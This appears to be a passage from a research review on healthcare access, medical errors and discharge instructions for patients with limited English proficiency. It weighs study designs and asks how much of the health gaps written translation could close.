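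Much of the insurance gap is tied to income, education and immigration. After adjustment for age, sex and marital status, Spanish speakers with LEP had 20.5 times the odds of being uninsured rather than privately insured, compared with people who spoke only English. Adjusting further for income, education and birthplace lowered the odds ratio to 4.7. KFF reports that people with LEP are about as likely as others to live with a full-time worker, but are more often in low-wage jobs that don't offer coverage.

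A usual source of care is the doctor, clinic or other place where a person normally goes when sick or in need of medical advice. People without one can still get treatment, but nobody routinely checks their blood pressure or notices that they have stopped taking a medicine. In a national study covering 2006 to 2016, summarized by Twersky and colleagues, the share of people with LEP who had a usual source of care rose from 45.3 percent before the ACA to 53.1 percent after it, still well below the 74 percent among other adults under 65. The share of people with LEP who went without needed care fell from 10.3 to 7.1 percent.

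Insurance accounts for only part of this. In the 2016 data, 45 percent of Spanish speakers under 65 with LEP lacked a usual provider, compared with 35 percent of other people with LEP and 26 percent of people who spoke only English. After Foiles Sifuentes and colleagues adjusted for insurance, income, education and birthplace, the Spanish speakers' odds of lacking a provider were still 1.64 times those of English-only speakers (interval 1.31 to 2.05). Applied to the 26 percent of English-only speakers without a provider, that ratio gives about 37 percent for the Spanish speakers, so roughly 11 points of the original 19-point gap remain after adjustment. Not every survey shows this gap. Twersky and colleagues also include one from Los Angeles in which English proficiency made no significant difference to having a regular doctor.

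### Getting into care and using it

An average such as 3.45 visits a year combines people who never see a doctor with people who go every month. It is the product of two numbers:

average visits per person = share of people with any visit × average visits among those people

Suppose 60 percent of one group see a doctor six times each, and 90 percent of another group see a doctor four times each. Both groups average 3.6 visits per person, so a survey of everyone would show no difference between them. A study based on clinic records would include only the people who saw a doctor, and would show the first group using 50 percent more care. It would miss a barrier to entering care, because such a barrier lowers the share of people with any visit.

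A 2007 California survey summarized by Twersky and colleagues showed a similar pattern among Asian adults. Those with LEP were less likely than other Asian adults to have seen a doctor in the past year. But those with LEP who had seen one averaged 5.73 visits, compared with 3.92 for bilingual adults proficient in English and 2.85 for those who spoke only English. Perhaps people with LEP waited until they were sicker, or needed extra appointments because they and their doctors struggled to understand each other. The differences among Latino adults were not significant.

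Some patients can't get an appointment because nobody at the clinic can talk to them on the phone. For *Access challenges for patients with limited English proficiency* (Uscher-Pines, Kapinos and colleagues, 2023), researchers posed as new patients seeking medication for depression and called California clinics that serve low-income patients. They called each clinic once in Spanish and once in English, using nearly identical scripts. Of the 239 clinics where at least one caller got through, 62 percent gave appointment details to the English-speaking caller and 41 percent to the Spanish-speaking caller. Staff at 43 clinics hung up on the Spanish-speaking caller or told her that nobody there spoke Spanish, which never happened to the English-speaking callers.

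For callers who were given appointment details, the wait was about five weeks in either language. The similar waits don't establish equal treatment, because the clinics that could handle a call in Spanish were probably the best prepared for Spanish-speaking patients. Still, the design separates language from income, insurance and health better than a survey can, because the callers had the same invented illness and the same kind of insurance.

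*Health Services Utilization by Low-Income Limited English Proficient Adults* (Graham, Jacobs and colleagues, 2007) found more visits among patients with LEP, but it included only people who already had access to care. It compared 567 adults with LEP and 1,162 English speakers at the University of Washington's hospitals and clinics between 1997 and 1999. All had Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and an assigned primary care clinic. The hospitals provided professional interpreters, usually in person, in more than 60 languages.

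Patients with LEP averaged 6.2 primary care visits a year, compared with 3.8 for English speakers. They were less likely to use the emergency department at all (31 percent compared with 47 percent). The abstract reports that they were 78 percent less likely to use it after adjustment, but the paper's odds ratio of 0.32 means 68 percent lower odds.

These results suggest that people with LEP will use primary care readily when they have insurance, a clinic and an interpreter. However, the researchers could include only people who had made at least one visit, and they identified LEP by whether a patient had ever used an interpreter. Patients who visit more often have more chances to be recorded with an interpreter, so this method tends to put frequent visitors in the LEP group. English speakers could also more easily get care elsewhere, where the researchers would not see it. Most of the patients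 with LEP spoke East African or Asian languages, and many were refugees with agencies helping them stay insured, so the results may not apply to groups such as uninsured Spanish speakers in Texas.

Other insured populations also do not show the national pattern. Among older Mexican Americans with Medicare, *Differences in hospitalizations, emergency room admissions, and outpatient visits* found no significant difference in outpatient visits between those interviewed in Spanish and in English, though the Spanish group had 1.53 times the odds of a hospital stay. In the London borough of Brent, where the National Health Service covers residents, *Exploring health inequalities by language proficiency* found that adults who were not proficient in English used more of every kind of care, after adjustment for age, deprivation and long-term illness.

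### When a health plan introduced interpreters

*Impact of interpreter services on delivery of health care to limited-English-proficient patients* (Jacobs, Lauderdale and colleagues, 2001) examines what happened when a large New England health maintenance organization (HMO) introduced professional interpreters for Spanish and Portuguese speakers. The HMO insured its members and treated them in its own clinics. (The review by Twersky and colleagues lists four HMOs, but the original abstract describes one.) The study included 4,380 adults who were members throughout the year before and the year after the interpreters were introduced.

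The researchers compared 327 people who used the interpreters with 4,053 randomly chosen other members. Office visits rose by 1.80 per person among interpreter users and by 0.70 in the comparison group, a difference of 1.10 visits. Filled prescriptions rose by 2.33 and 0.86, respectively. Gaps in flu vaccination and two kinds of screening exam also narrowed.

The Kaiser researchers used the same before-and-after subtraction for patients who changed doctors. The weakness here is how people entered the interpreter group. A Portuguese speaker who fell ill in the second year would have made more visits and used an interpreter during them, even if the interpreters had no effect on how often she went. Comparing all the Spanish and Portuguese speakers, whether or not they used an interpreter, with everybody else would have avoided this problem.

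The extra prescriptions and vaccinations make it plausible that better communication led to more treatment, but the study did not measure patients' health. Its patients already had insurance and access to a clinic. Because the study was of spoken interpretation, it provides no evidence on whether written translation would have the same effect.

### Whether low use means unmet need

Adults with LEP may receive less care because they go without care they need, because they are healthier, or because English speakers get a lot of care that does them little good. Each probably accounts for some of the national gap.

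The health of Hispanic adults with LEP is hard to judge from surveys. In MEPS, 62 percent of them reported no chronic condition, compared with 57 percent of English-proficient Hispanic adults and 42 percent of non-Hispanic adults. People who migrate tend to be healthier than average, which researchers call the healthy immigrant effect. But poor access to care can also make a population look healthier than it is, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have high blood pressure for years without a diagnosis.

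Comparing people with the same diagnosis avoids part of this difficulty. *Specialty Care Utilization Among Adults with Limited English Proficiency* (Himmelstein, Cai and colleagues, 2022) counted visits to 28 kinds of doctor, this time including people interviewed in any language other than English. Among people with diabetes, those with LEP saw endocrinologists, who specialize in hormones and diabetes, at 0.67 times the rate of English speakers (interval 0.53 to 0.85). Among people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a serious lung condition, the ratio for visits to lung specialists was 0.41. Among people with arthritis, the two groups did not differ in visits to rheumatologists. The researchers had no data on the severity of illness, and the gaps shrank when they also adjusted for insurance, income and education.

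Unnecessary care among English speakers is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The 2021 spending study argues that the gap is substantially larger than published estimates of overtreatment. It also found that people with LEP missed recommended preventive screening much more often than others. Because guidelines specify who should be screened, these missed screenings are underuse, but they don't show how many of the other missing visits would have been useful.

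Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 41 percent of adults with LEP said they had gone without care, compared with 30 percent of English-proficient adults, according to *Delayed and forgone health care among adults with limited english proficiency*. The difference was no longer significant after adjustment for demographic, socioeconomic and health factors. This suggests that much of the unmet need is associated with poverty and poor health, though self-reports can't capture needs that people don't know they have.

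Twersky and colleagues cite research finding that people with LEP make fewer preventable emergency visits, such as those for uncontrolled asthma or diabetes. Missing a lot of necessary care should lead to more of these visits, so the finding is some evidence of better health. But people who are put off by clinics may avoid emergency departments too.

A better test would measure everyone's blood sugar and blood pressure, diagnosed or not, and compare visits among people with equally poor results. NHANES, the national examination survey that is the source of some of the diabetes findings, already takes these measurements and asks how often people see a health professional. Adding questions about why people didn't see one would help separate those who saw no need for a doctor from those who couldn't afford one or couldn't make themselves understood on the phone.

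## Harm from medical errors

Patients with LEP may face a higher risk of harm from medical treatment. The evidence usually cited is *Language proficiency and adverse events in US hospitals* (Divi, Koss and colleagues, 2007), a pilot study in which 49.1 percent of adverse events among patients with LEP caused physical harm, compared with 29.5 percent among English speakers. Those percentages are shares of the incidents that hospital staff reported, so they don't measure the chance that a hospital stay will harm a patient. Studies that estimated that chance had conflicting results. The most thorough study of children found about twice the risk, while a large study of adults found no increase.

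### Incident reports from six hospitals

Hospital staff file an incident report when something goes wrong or nearly does, such as a missed dose or a fall. Divi and colleagues at the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, collected 1,083 of these reports from six US hospitals between February and August 2005, 832 about English speakers and 251 about patients with LEP. A nurse classified each report by how much harm the patient suffered, what had failed and why. A physician who recoded a small sample agreed with her every time.

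An adverse event usually means harm caused by care rather than by the illness. Divi and colleagues used the term for every reported incident, most of which harmed nobody.

| Effect on the patient | English-speaking | LEP |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 366 | 89 |
| No detectable harm | 194 | 24 |
| Minimal temporary harm | 177 | 58 |
| Moderate temporary harm | 46 | 43 |
| Severe temporary harm | 7 | 7 |
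| Severe permanent harm | 1 | 0 |
| Death | 3 | 1 |
| All classified incidents | 794 | 222 |

The five rows from minimal harm to death account for 29.5 percent of incidents among English speakers (234 of 794) and 49.1 percent among patients with LEP (109 of 222). The other 67 reports had too little detail for the nurse to judge the harm.

When incidents caused harm, it tended to be worse for patients with LEP. The harm was moderate or worse in 51 of their 109 harmful incidents (46.8 percent), compared with 57 of 234 for English speakers (24.4 percent). Most of that difference comes from moderate harm. Severe harm and death made up 3.6 percent of all classified incidents in the LEP group and 1.4 percent in the English-speaking group, but these percentages are based on only 8 and 11 incidents.

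The nurse attributed about 52 percent of the LEP incidents to a communication failure, compared with 36 percent of the others. This category includes poor record-keeping and misunderstandings between staff. One subcategory, "questionable advice/interpretation," accounted for 11.2 percent of LEP incidents and 3.5 percent of the others. It refers to how staff gave or understood directions about care, not to the work of interpreters. Staff also misjudged patients' needs more often in the LEP incidents (14.7 percent, compared with 6.4 percent). Inaccurate or incomplete information accounted for about 16 percent of incidents in both groups.

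None of the six reporting systems had a field for the patient's language, so the hospitals had to work out which reports concerned patients with LEP. If they sometimes relied on mentions of an interpreter or a misunderstanding, the LEP sample would overrepresent communication failures.

### From reported incidents to risk

Divi and colleagues could not calculate how often incidents happened because they did not have the number of patients in each language group. The hospitals found it too burdensome to sort their admissions by language. The number of reports can't be used instead, because the researchers asked each hospital for 20 reports from each group, or all of them if it had fewer. AHRQ's summary of the study nevertheless states that adverse events were more common in patients with LEP.

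A group can suffer less harm overall even when a larger share of its incidents are harmful. Suppose 1,000 English speakers have 100 incidents, 30 of them harmful, and 1,000 patients with LEP have 40 incidents, 20 of them harmful. The patients with LEP have fewer harmful incidents, even though 50 percent of their incidents are harmful, compared with 30 percent for English speakers.

UNSW's *Cancer patients from migrant backgrounds have a 1 in 3 chance* (2025) describes a review of 628 patients' records at four Australian cancer services, of which 212 (34%) contained at least one safety event. The review included only patients from migrant backgrounds, so it can't show whether other patients had safety events less often.

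The mix of hospitals also complicates the comparison. One hospital supplied 157 of the 251 LEP reports (63 percent) but 161 of the 832 English-speaking ones (19 percent), while another supplied a single LEP report. For example, if 60 percent of incidents at the first hospital and 20 percent at the other five caused harm, regardless of language, the pooled harm rate would still be 45 percent for patients with LEP and 28 percent for English speakers. That 17-point difference would be most of the published gap.

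Divi and colleagues compared the two groups within each hospital in their statistical tests, and the difference in harm remained significant, so the mix of hospitals probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the paper reports percentages only for all six hospitals combined, so the gap within a typical hospital could be much smaller than 20 points.

The researchers also had no data on race or literacy, and they did not adjust for age or illness. A fall that bruises a healthy 40-year-old can break a frail 80-year-old's hip, so if the patients with LEP were older or sicker, their incidents would cause more harm even with perfect communication.

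### How much under-reporting would matter

Staff may also be less likely to hear about minor incidents involving patients with LEP. A patient who speaks little English may not complain, for example, that her tablet came three hours late. An anesthetist interviewed for *Beyond the report*, a study of incident reporting in maternity care, thought incidents affecting non-English speakers might be under-reported because communication was so difficult.

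Suppose that staff reported every harmful incident in the LEP group but missed some harmless ones. If *x* is the number they missed, the two groups would have the same harm rate when:

109 / (222 + *x*) = 234 / 794

This gives an *x* of about 148. The LEP group would then have had 261 harmless incidents, of which staff reported only 113. They would have missed the other 57 percent, in addition to whatever share they missed among English speakers.

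Voluntary reporting misses most incidents. When researchers searched for drug-related harm among hospitalized children, incident reports already filed included only 3.7 percent of the cases they found. Because so few incidents are reported, even a modest difference in what staff think is worth reporting could distort a comparison based on these reports.

Under-reporting is a less convincing explanation for the difference in severity. Moderate or worse harm made up 7.2 percent of classified incidents among English speakers and 23.0 percent among patients with LEP. Under-reporting could account for that gap only if staff had missed about 490 of some 710 incidents in the LEP group, all of them minor or harmless, while reporting every serious one. If patients with LEP can't describe a new pain or a bad reaction to a drug, staff may miss harm as well as near misses, and the true gap would be larger.

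*Inpatient patient safety events in vulnerable populations* (Schulson, Novack and colleagues, 2020) tested for reporting bias by counting incidents in two ways across 141,877 adult stays at one academic hospital between 2014 and 2018. About 10 percent of the stays were by patients whose preferred language was not English. The first count used voluntary staff reports. For the second, software searched the electronic record for signs of harm, such as very low blood sugar in a patient on insulin, a bloodstream infection or a dose of naloxone, the antidote to opioids. The second count didn't depend on anyone noticing a problem and deciding to report it.

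After adjustment, patients with LEP had 0.89 times as many voluntary reports as English speakers (interval 0.85 to 0.94). For events that the software detected, the ratio was 0.97 (0.89 to 1.05), so there was no sign of extra risk. Schulson and colleagues think staff probably under-report incidents involving patients with LEP. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the intervals overlap and the methods detect different things. For example, a blood test can't reveal a fall or a consent form that the patient didn't understand.

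The results also vary by language. For Spanish speakers, the appendix to Schulson (2020) gives ratios of 0.90 for voluntary reports and 1.10 for automated detection, the pattern that under-reporting would produce. For Chinese speakers, the ratios were 0.85 and 0.81. Because both are low, they suggest that Chinese speakers did have fewer of these events, or that they were healthier in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

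If staff at the six hospitals had failed to report 11 percent of the harmless LEP incidents, including them would lower the harm rate in the 2007 result only from 49 to 46 percent. Under-reporting could explain the whole gap only if it was about five times as severe in those hospitals in 2005, or if it affected harmless incidents much more than harmful ones.

### Active searches for harm in children

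The most thorough comparison covers 1,666 families with a child in one of seven North American teaching hospitals between December 2014 and January 2017. Researchers asked the parents which language they felt most comfortable speaking to a doctor or nurse. Parents in 147 families (8.8 percent) named a language other than English, most often Spanish. The question measured language preference rather than LEP.

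Every weekday, clinicians on the research team read the children's records, checked incident reports and asked hospital staff about possible errors. They also interviewed families before discharge, and weekly during longer stays. Pairs of physicians who did not know the parents' language then decided whether each suspected event was real, whether it had harmed the child, and whether an error had caused it. Unlike the 2007 study, this one used "adverse event" only for events that caused harm.

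At least one adverse event occurred in 26 of the 147 children whose parents preferred a language other than English (17.7 percent) and in 146 of the 1,519 other children (9.6 percent). After adjustment for the parents' race and education, the child's chronic conditions, length of stay and other factors, the odds ratio was 2.1 (interval 1.2 to 3.7). Applied to the other children's 9.6 percent risk, this gives a risk of about 18 percent (plausible range 11 to 28 percent). For preventable events, those clearly caused by an error, the odds ratio was 2.3 (1.2 to 4.2).

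This is much better evidence than the 2007 percentages, because the researchers knew how many children were in each group and did not rely on voluntary staff reports. The estimate is still imprecise because only 26 children in the smaller group were affected. Those children were also more likely to have a complex chronic condition (41 percent against 24 percent). The researchers adjusted for this but had no direct measure of how ill each child was on admission.

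Unexpectedly, children whose parents had attended college had 1.8 times the odds of an adverse event. These children may have been sicker, or their parents may have pointed out problems that staff then recorded. The association weakened but did not disappear when the researchers removed events that only families had reported. If detection depends partly on parents being confident enough to point out problems, the study may have missed some harm to children whose parents were uncomfortable in English, and the true gap would be wider.

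All seven hospitals had interpreters available, but the researchers did not record how often anyone used them. Staff also did not recognize that at least 24 of the 147 parents preferred another language, and those parents completed the survey in English. A study based on staff records would have misclassified these parents.

Two earlier studies at Seattle Children's Hospital looked at rarer and more serious events. *Are language barriers associated with serious medical events in hospitalized pediatric patients?* (Cohen, 2005) found similar event rates overall in families who did and did not ask for an interpreter, but among Spanish speakers who asked for one, the odds of an event were about 2.3 times those among English speakers.

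The hospital then expanded its interpreter services. *Association Between Language, Serious Adverse Events, and Length of Stay* (Lion, Rafton and colleagues, 2013) examined 33,885 admissions from 2007 to 2009. Staff and families had reported only 87 serious events, 12 of them in children from Spanish-speaking families. The adjusted odds ratio for Spanish speakers was 1.83 (confidence interval 0.98 to 3.39), which narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall from 2.3 to 1.83 might reflect better interpreting, but with 12 events it could easily be chance.

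There were no reports from the 1,304 admissions of children whose families spoke other languages. At the English speakers' rate, one would expect about three, and chance alone would produce zero about 4 percent of the time. Lion and colleagues acknowledge that staff or families may have been less likely to report these events. Among children who had a serious event, those from Spanish-speaking families stayed in the hospital for an average of 26 days, compared with 12.7 days for English speakers, after adjustment for age and chronic illness. The longer stays could reflect more serious harm, as in the 2007 study, or more difficulty arranging care at home.

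Hospital-acquired infections are less subject to reporting bias because a laboratory test usually confirms them. *Equity Initiatives Improve Healthcare-Associated Infections*, from Seattle Children's, describes a study of 8,269 patients with central catheters (tubes placed in a large vein). Patients who spoke a language other than English had higher rates of bloodstream infection, even after adjustment for patient and catheter factors.

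### Larger studies, mostly of adults

A Kaiser study of 6,813 infections at 21 Northern California hospitals from 2019 to 2023 also found that Spanish-speaking adults had higher rates of hospital infection from central lines, urinary catheters and surgery, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Spanish-speaking patients face higher HAI risk, Kaiser study finds*. This contrasts with the automated results from Schulson and colleagues, but those combined bloodstream infections with eight other kinds of event, which could have hidden a difference in any one of them.

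*The impact of hospital language on the rate of in-hospital harm* (Reaume, Batista and colleagues, 2020) used diagnosis codes to identify harm across 106,879 hospital stays by people receiving home care in Ontario. Harm occurred in 7.63 percent of stays by patients whose primary language was neither English nor French, compared with 6.29 percent for English speakers and 6.15 percent for French speakers. The first group was on average about four years older than the English speakers and had more cognitive impairment. The researchers did not test whether the gap remained after adjusting for those differences.

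The main question was whether patients do better in a hospital that works in their language. French speakers came to harm in 5.93 percent of stays at hospitals that must offer services in French, and in 6.75 percent at other hospitals. English speakers and speakers of other languages did worse at the bilingual hospitals, which suggests that those hospitals treated more difficult cases. French speakers' lower rate there is consistent with a shared language preventing harm. However, none of the differences was statistically significant after adjustment for patient and hospital characteristics.

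Deaths are even harder to overlook than infections. Hines, Andrews and colleagues (2014), in *Disparities in Rates of Inpatient Mortality and Adverse Events*, analyzed about 3.76 million California hospital records from 2009. Patients who spoke Spanish or an Asian or Pacific Island language were generally no more likely than English speakers to die in the hospital of a heart attack, heart failure, stroke, pneumonia or gastrointestinal bleeding. The exception was that Japanese speakers had a higher death rate from stroke. Spanish-speaking Hispanic patients died of pneumonia less often than English-speaking Hispanic patients (28 versus 34 deaths per 1,000 admissions).

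These results make a large effect of language on hospital deaths unlikely, but they are weak evidence about errors, which cause only a small share of deaths from these conditions. Hines and colleagues adjusted for patients' other diagnoses without separating those present on admission from those that developed later, which may have hidden some harm. If a patient caught an infection in the hospital and died, the model could count the infection as part of her original illness and overestimate her risk of death at admission.

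In the same study, serious tears during deliveries without instruments occurred in 18.6 of every 1,000 births to Spanish-speaking Hispanic women and 15.0 of every 1,000 to English-speaking Hispanic women. A language barrier might cause such a difference if a midwife or doctor can't tell a woman when to stop pushing. But white English-speaking women had a higher rate than either group, at 22.4. The researchers also adjusted only for age, not for the baby's size or whether it was the mother's first birth, both of which affect the risk.

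Hospitals could reduce reporting bias by making it easier for patients to report problems themselves. Boston Children's Hospital is testing a tool that asks families about safety concerns by text or email in several languages, and a pilot on one ward narrowed the gap in reporting between language groups. Such a tool would probably increase the number of recorded incidents among patients with LEP, at least at first, even if their care became no more dangerous.

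## How far language barriers explain the gaps, and what written translation could fix

Papers that test machine translation tend to open with the health gaps and reach language models within a page. Anyaegbuna and colleagues do this in their introduction. They cite poorer control of diabetes, asthma and blood pressure, fewer outpatient visits and more harmful medical errors, then note that professional translation is costly and often unavailable, and suggest that LLMs could help. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

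1. Patients with LEP have worse health or worse care than other patients.
2. The language barrier causes some of that difference.
3. Part of the harm comes from written information that patients can't read.
4. A translation would give them that information in a form they can use.
5. Software can translate it well enough.

All five steps could hold and the benefit could still be small, because each may account for only a fraction of the one before. The evidence for the first step is good for diabetes and conflicting for blood pressure, and for harm in the hospital it varies by study.

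### Other explanations for the same gaps

People with LEP differ from English speakers in many ways besides language. They are much more likely to be uninsured. In California, they also have lower incomes and are more likely to describe their health as fair or poor, according to the California Health Care Foundation's *Language Barriers and Health Equity* (2024).

Any of these differences could produce a health gap even if every patient understood every word. A woman without insurance may know exactly how much insulin she needs but take half to make it last. A man without legal status may stay away from clinics because he fears deportation, even if he speaks English well.

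Health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information, is harder to separate from language. Someone who left school at ten may struggle with a dosing schedule in any language, and will often have had less chance to learn English. Researchers who ignore schooling would attribute the effects of both low health literacy and limited English to the language barrier.

The evidence on discrimination is mixed. The California Health Care Foundation found that people with LEP reported more discrimination in health care. In the national survey by Gonzalez-Barrera and colleagues, 13 percent of adults with LEP said a provider or staff member had treated them unfairly or with disrespect, not significantly more than among English-proficient adults. Fewer than 600 of the 6,292 respondents took that survey in a language other than English, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

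Statistical adjustment can't fully separate the effect of language from other explanations, because some of those, like the number of doctor visits in the national diabetes data, are partly results of the language barrier. In the same survey, 34 percent of adults with LEP said difficulty with English had made it hard to fill out a health care provider's forms. Some people may be uninsured because they couldn't complete an English application, and others because of immigration law, but most datasets don't record the reason.

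### Designs that separate language from the rest

A better approach is to study cases where chance, rather than the patient's circumstances, decided whether she could use her own language. Switzerland allocates newly arrived refugees at random to German-, French- or Italian-speaking cantons and seldom lets them move. A pregnant woman from Côte d'Ivoire might be sent to French-speaking Geneva or German-speaking Zurich.

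Auer and Kunz (2025), in *Communication Barriers and Infant Health*, compared the babies of refugees from French- and Italian-speaking countries. Babies whose mothers ended up in a region with a familiar language weighed 72 grams (2.2 percent) more on average. Their rate of low birth weight (under 2,500 grams) was 2.9 percentage points lower. The average rate was about 7 percent.

Because the allocation was random, differences in schooling, income or legal status should largely cancel out. Auer and Kunz also found no sign that the mothers' earnings explained the result, and the gain in birth weight also appeared among women who were already pregnant on arrival. The benefit was largest for mothers from countries where medical staff seldom attend births, which fits the idea that they learned about services such as check-ups. The region's language mattered less where mothers had well-informed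 compatriots nearby.

This is probably the strongest evidence that a language barrier itself harms health. But the refugees in Geneva could talk to their neighbors and read food labels as well as understand their midwives, so we can't attribute the 72 grams to medical communication alone, much less to written instructions.

In *Language Barriers and Immigrant Health*, Clarke and Isphording (2017) used the age at which child migrants reached Australia to estimate how English affects health. Children who arrive at four usually end up with better English than those who arrive at fourteen, but they also spend longer in Australian schools. For children who already speak English, arriving later changes their schooling but not their English. Comparing the effect of arrival age across children from different language backgrounds therefore helps isolate the effect of English. They estimate that poor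 English lowers a person's health score by between half and one standard deviation, a large effect. That estimate includes everything English does for someone's health over a lifetime, such as helping her get a safer job, so translating a discharge sheet would not address most of it.

Narrower studies look at whether doctors speak their patients' language. At Kaiser, patients' blood sugar improved after they switched to a Spanish-speaking doctor. In Canada, where public insurance removes much of the coverage problem, Reaume (2024) compared patients whose family doctor did or did not speak their language. Among people who spoke neither English nor French, those with a matching doctor had a 13 percent lower death rate (interval 7 to 18 percent), with smaller reductions in emergency visits and hospital stays. French speakers did no better with a French-speaking doctor, perhaps because many of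 them also speak English well. In both studies, patients with a matching doctor may have differed in other ways, such as having families who took better care of them.

*Patient–Provider Language Concordance and Health Outcomes* (Hsueh, 2019) found less encouraging results in the wider literature, where some studies showed a benefit from a shared language and others showed no association. Most of the studies measured people only once, and Hsueh calls for more that follow patients over time and use natural experiments. Together, the better-designed studies make it likely that language barriers cause some of the health gaps, but they don't show how much of any particular gap in the United States is due to language.

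### From spoken English to written information

Nearly all of this evidence is about speech, or about speech and writing together. In a scoping review often cited for the claim that patients with LEP do worse, Twersky and colleagues included only results based on spoken English, to separate the effects of spoken language from those of literacy. They excluded studies whose definition of LEP wasn't clearly about speech, as well as studies of specific interventions. The 137 studies they reviewed therefore bear only indirectly on written material and can't show whether translating it helps.

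In a survey by Gonzalez-Barrera and colleagues, 30 percent of adults with LEP reported difficulty understanding a provider's instructions in the past three years, and 27 percent reported trouble filling a prescription or understanding how to use it. Neither question separated spoken from written information. But even among those who saw a provider who spoke their language in at least half of their visits, four in ten had faced some language barrier. Bilingual providers evidently don't remove every barrier, and some of those that remain probably involve written information.

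*Language barriers and understanding of hospital discharge instructions* (Karliner, Auerbach and colleagues, 2012) studied 308 patients from two urban hospitals, 203 of them with LEP. According to the summary in *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients* (Chauhan, Walton and colleagues, 2020), most of those with LEP had a poor understanding of their medicines and of what kind of follow-up appointment they had. Each additional medicine reduced understanding by 10 to 15 percent, regardless of the patient's other characteristics. A patient with nine prescriptions has to remember them as well as overcome the language barrier, which is a good reason to provide the list in writing.

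Simple instructions may not need a translated sheet. In *Impact of language concordant care on comprehension and adherence*, 93 percent of 43 hospital patients who preferred a language other than English said they had understood the infection precautions, compared with 97 percent of English speakers. The difference was not statistically significant. Relatives or other informal helpers had interpreted for most of the 43. Self-reports tend to overstate understanding, but handwashing is also much easier to explain than tapering a steroid.

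A careful spoken explanation helps patients understand harder material but may not close the gap. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs*, physicians went through the plan aloud and asked patients to repeat it back. Understanding improved in both language groups, but the 22 patients who did not speak English understood less both before and after.

### How many patients get instructions in their language

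The most quoted figure is that 8 percent of patients who preferred a language other than English had discharge instructions in their own language. It comes from *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which examined 200 discharge records from one New England hospital. Half belonged to these patients and half to patients who preferred English, matched by diagnosis and age. All 100 patients who preferred English had instructions in English. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) cite the 8 percent figure in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* to motivate their own test of translation software.

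Those 8 were four of the 20 Spanish speakers, two of the 20 Haitian Creole speakers, and one each of the 20 Cape Verdean Creole speakers and 20 Vietnamese speakers. None were among the 20 who spoke other languages. Because the researchers took equal numbers from each group, the 8 percent doesn't represent the hospital as a whole. If half of its patients who preferred a language other than English spoke Spanish and the rest were split evenly among the other four groups, the share would be 12.5 percent, which is still very low for a hospital with a national reputation for health equity.

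Other hospitals do better, at least with some kinds of text. Taira and Orue (2019), in *Language assistance for limited English proficiency patients in a public ED*, reviewed two days of visits to a Los Angeles emergency department, where almost everyone who preferred another language spoke Spanish. Of 95 patients who had asked for an interpreter and then went home, 66 (69 percent) received a ready-made leaflet in their language. Only 32 (34 percent) received free-text instructions in Spanish, and 24 of those texts contained obvious errors, mostly from translation software, so only 8 of the 95 patients received free-text Spanish instructions without an obvious error. One common mistake was translating "US" in "your US was normal" as "United States" instead of "ultrasound".

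Jiang, Sats and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the gaps*, observed 175 discharges at two New York emergency departments in 2023 and 2024. Of the patients who preferred a language other than English, 55 percent received documents in that language and 45 percent did not. (The abstract gives 55 percent as the share who did not, but the results and discussion both give it as the share who did.) Only 12 percent had their spoken discharge conversation in a language they didn't prefer. The written gap at these hospitals was therefore several times as large as the spoken one, although staff knew they were being observed and may have called interpreters more often than usual.

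Surveys of hospitals make translated discharge instructions look more common than patients' records do. *Impact of standardized, language-concordant hospital discharge instructions on postdischarge medication questions* (Khoong, Sherwin and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which about 60 percent of hospitals provided discharge instructions in their most common non-English language, and about 25 percent in more than one. A hospital can be correctly counted as providing Spanish instructions even if most of its Spanish-speaking patients leave with English ones.

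### Thinner instructions in any language

Patients who prefer another language may also get less information in their instructions. Austad and colleagues had physicians rate each set of instructions on six topics, such as medication changes and follow-up. Overall quality was almost identical for English speakers and patients who preferred another language, at about 71 percent of a perfect score. But return precautions, the warning signs that should bring a patient back, scored 88.8 percent for English speakers and 80.5 percent for patients who preferred another language. Scores for return precautions were lowest among speakers of Cape Verdean Creole (72.0 percent) and Haitian Creole (73.8 percent).

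The New York difference was larger. Return precautions appeared in 61 percent of the documents for patients who preferred a language other than English, versus 91 percent of those for English speakers. Medication changes appeared in 74 versus 88 percent, and the diagnosis in 77 versus 88 percent.

A faithful translation cannot add warning signs that the English sheet leaves out, and translation by itself does not make a text easier to read. The New England instructions were written at an eighth- or ninth-grade level, whereas the American Medical Association suggests sixth grade. An evaluator should therefore check the English source before scoring the translation.

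### Patients a translated page would miss

Some patients can't read comfortably in any language. Austad and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have written less for Creole speakers because Creole languages have spoken origins and the clinicians doubted, rightly or wrongly, that these patients would read the instructions. For patients who really can't read them, a recording or a phone call would help more than a printed page.

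Some clinics may have few patients who can't read their own language well. In *Cross-cultural communication in a women's health service*, 97 percent of 66 respondents said they read their own language well or very well, while 34 percent said the same of English. About 78 percent wanted written information in their interpreter's language, but staff had offered it to only 43 percent. The reading figures are self-ratings, and people who read poorly are less likely to answer a questionnaire. The figures wouldn't apply to groups such as older refugees who never went to school.

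Other patients never receive a discharge sheet because they don't get care in the first place. In the national survey, a quarter of adults with LEP said that language had made it hard to schedule an appointment. A translated website or a Spanish-speaking receptionist might help some of them, but not those who stay away because of the cost.

These losses multiply. As a rough guide:

gap closed = whole gap × share caused by language × share of that caused by unreadable documents × share of patients who can read and use a translation

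Suppose that, for every 100 patients, 10 more have poorly controlled diabetes among those with LEP than among English speakers. If language causes half of that gap, unreadable documents cause 40 percent of the language effect, and 80 percent of patients can use a translation, then perfect translation would close 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.6 points of the 10-point gap. These inputs are invented because nobody has measured them. Halving the effect a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs, so detecting a 1.6-point improvement takes roughly 40 times as many patients as detecting a 10-point one. A trial of ordinary size could therefore find no change in HbA1c even if the translations worked as intended.

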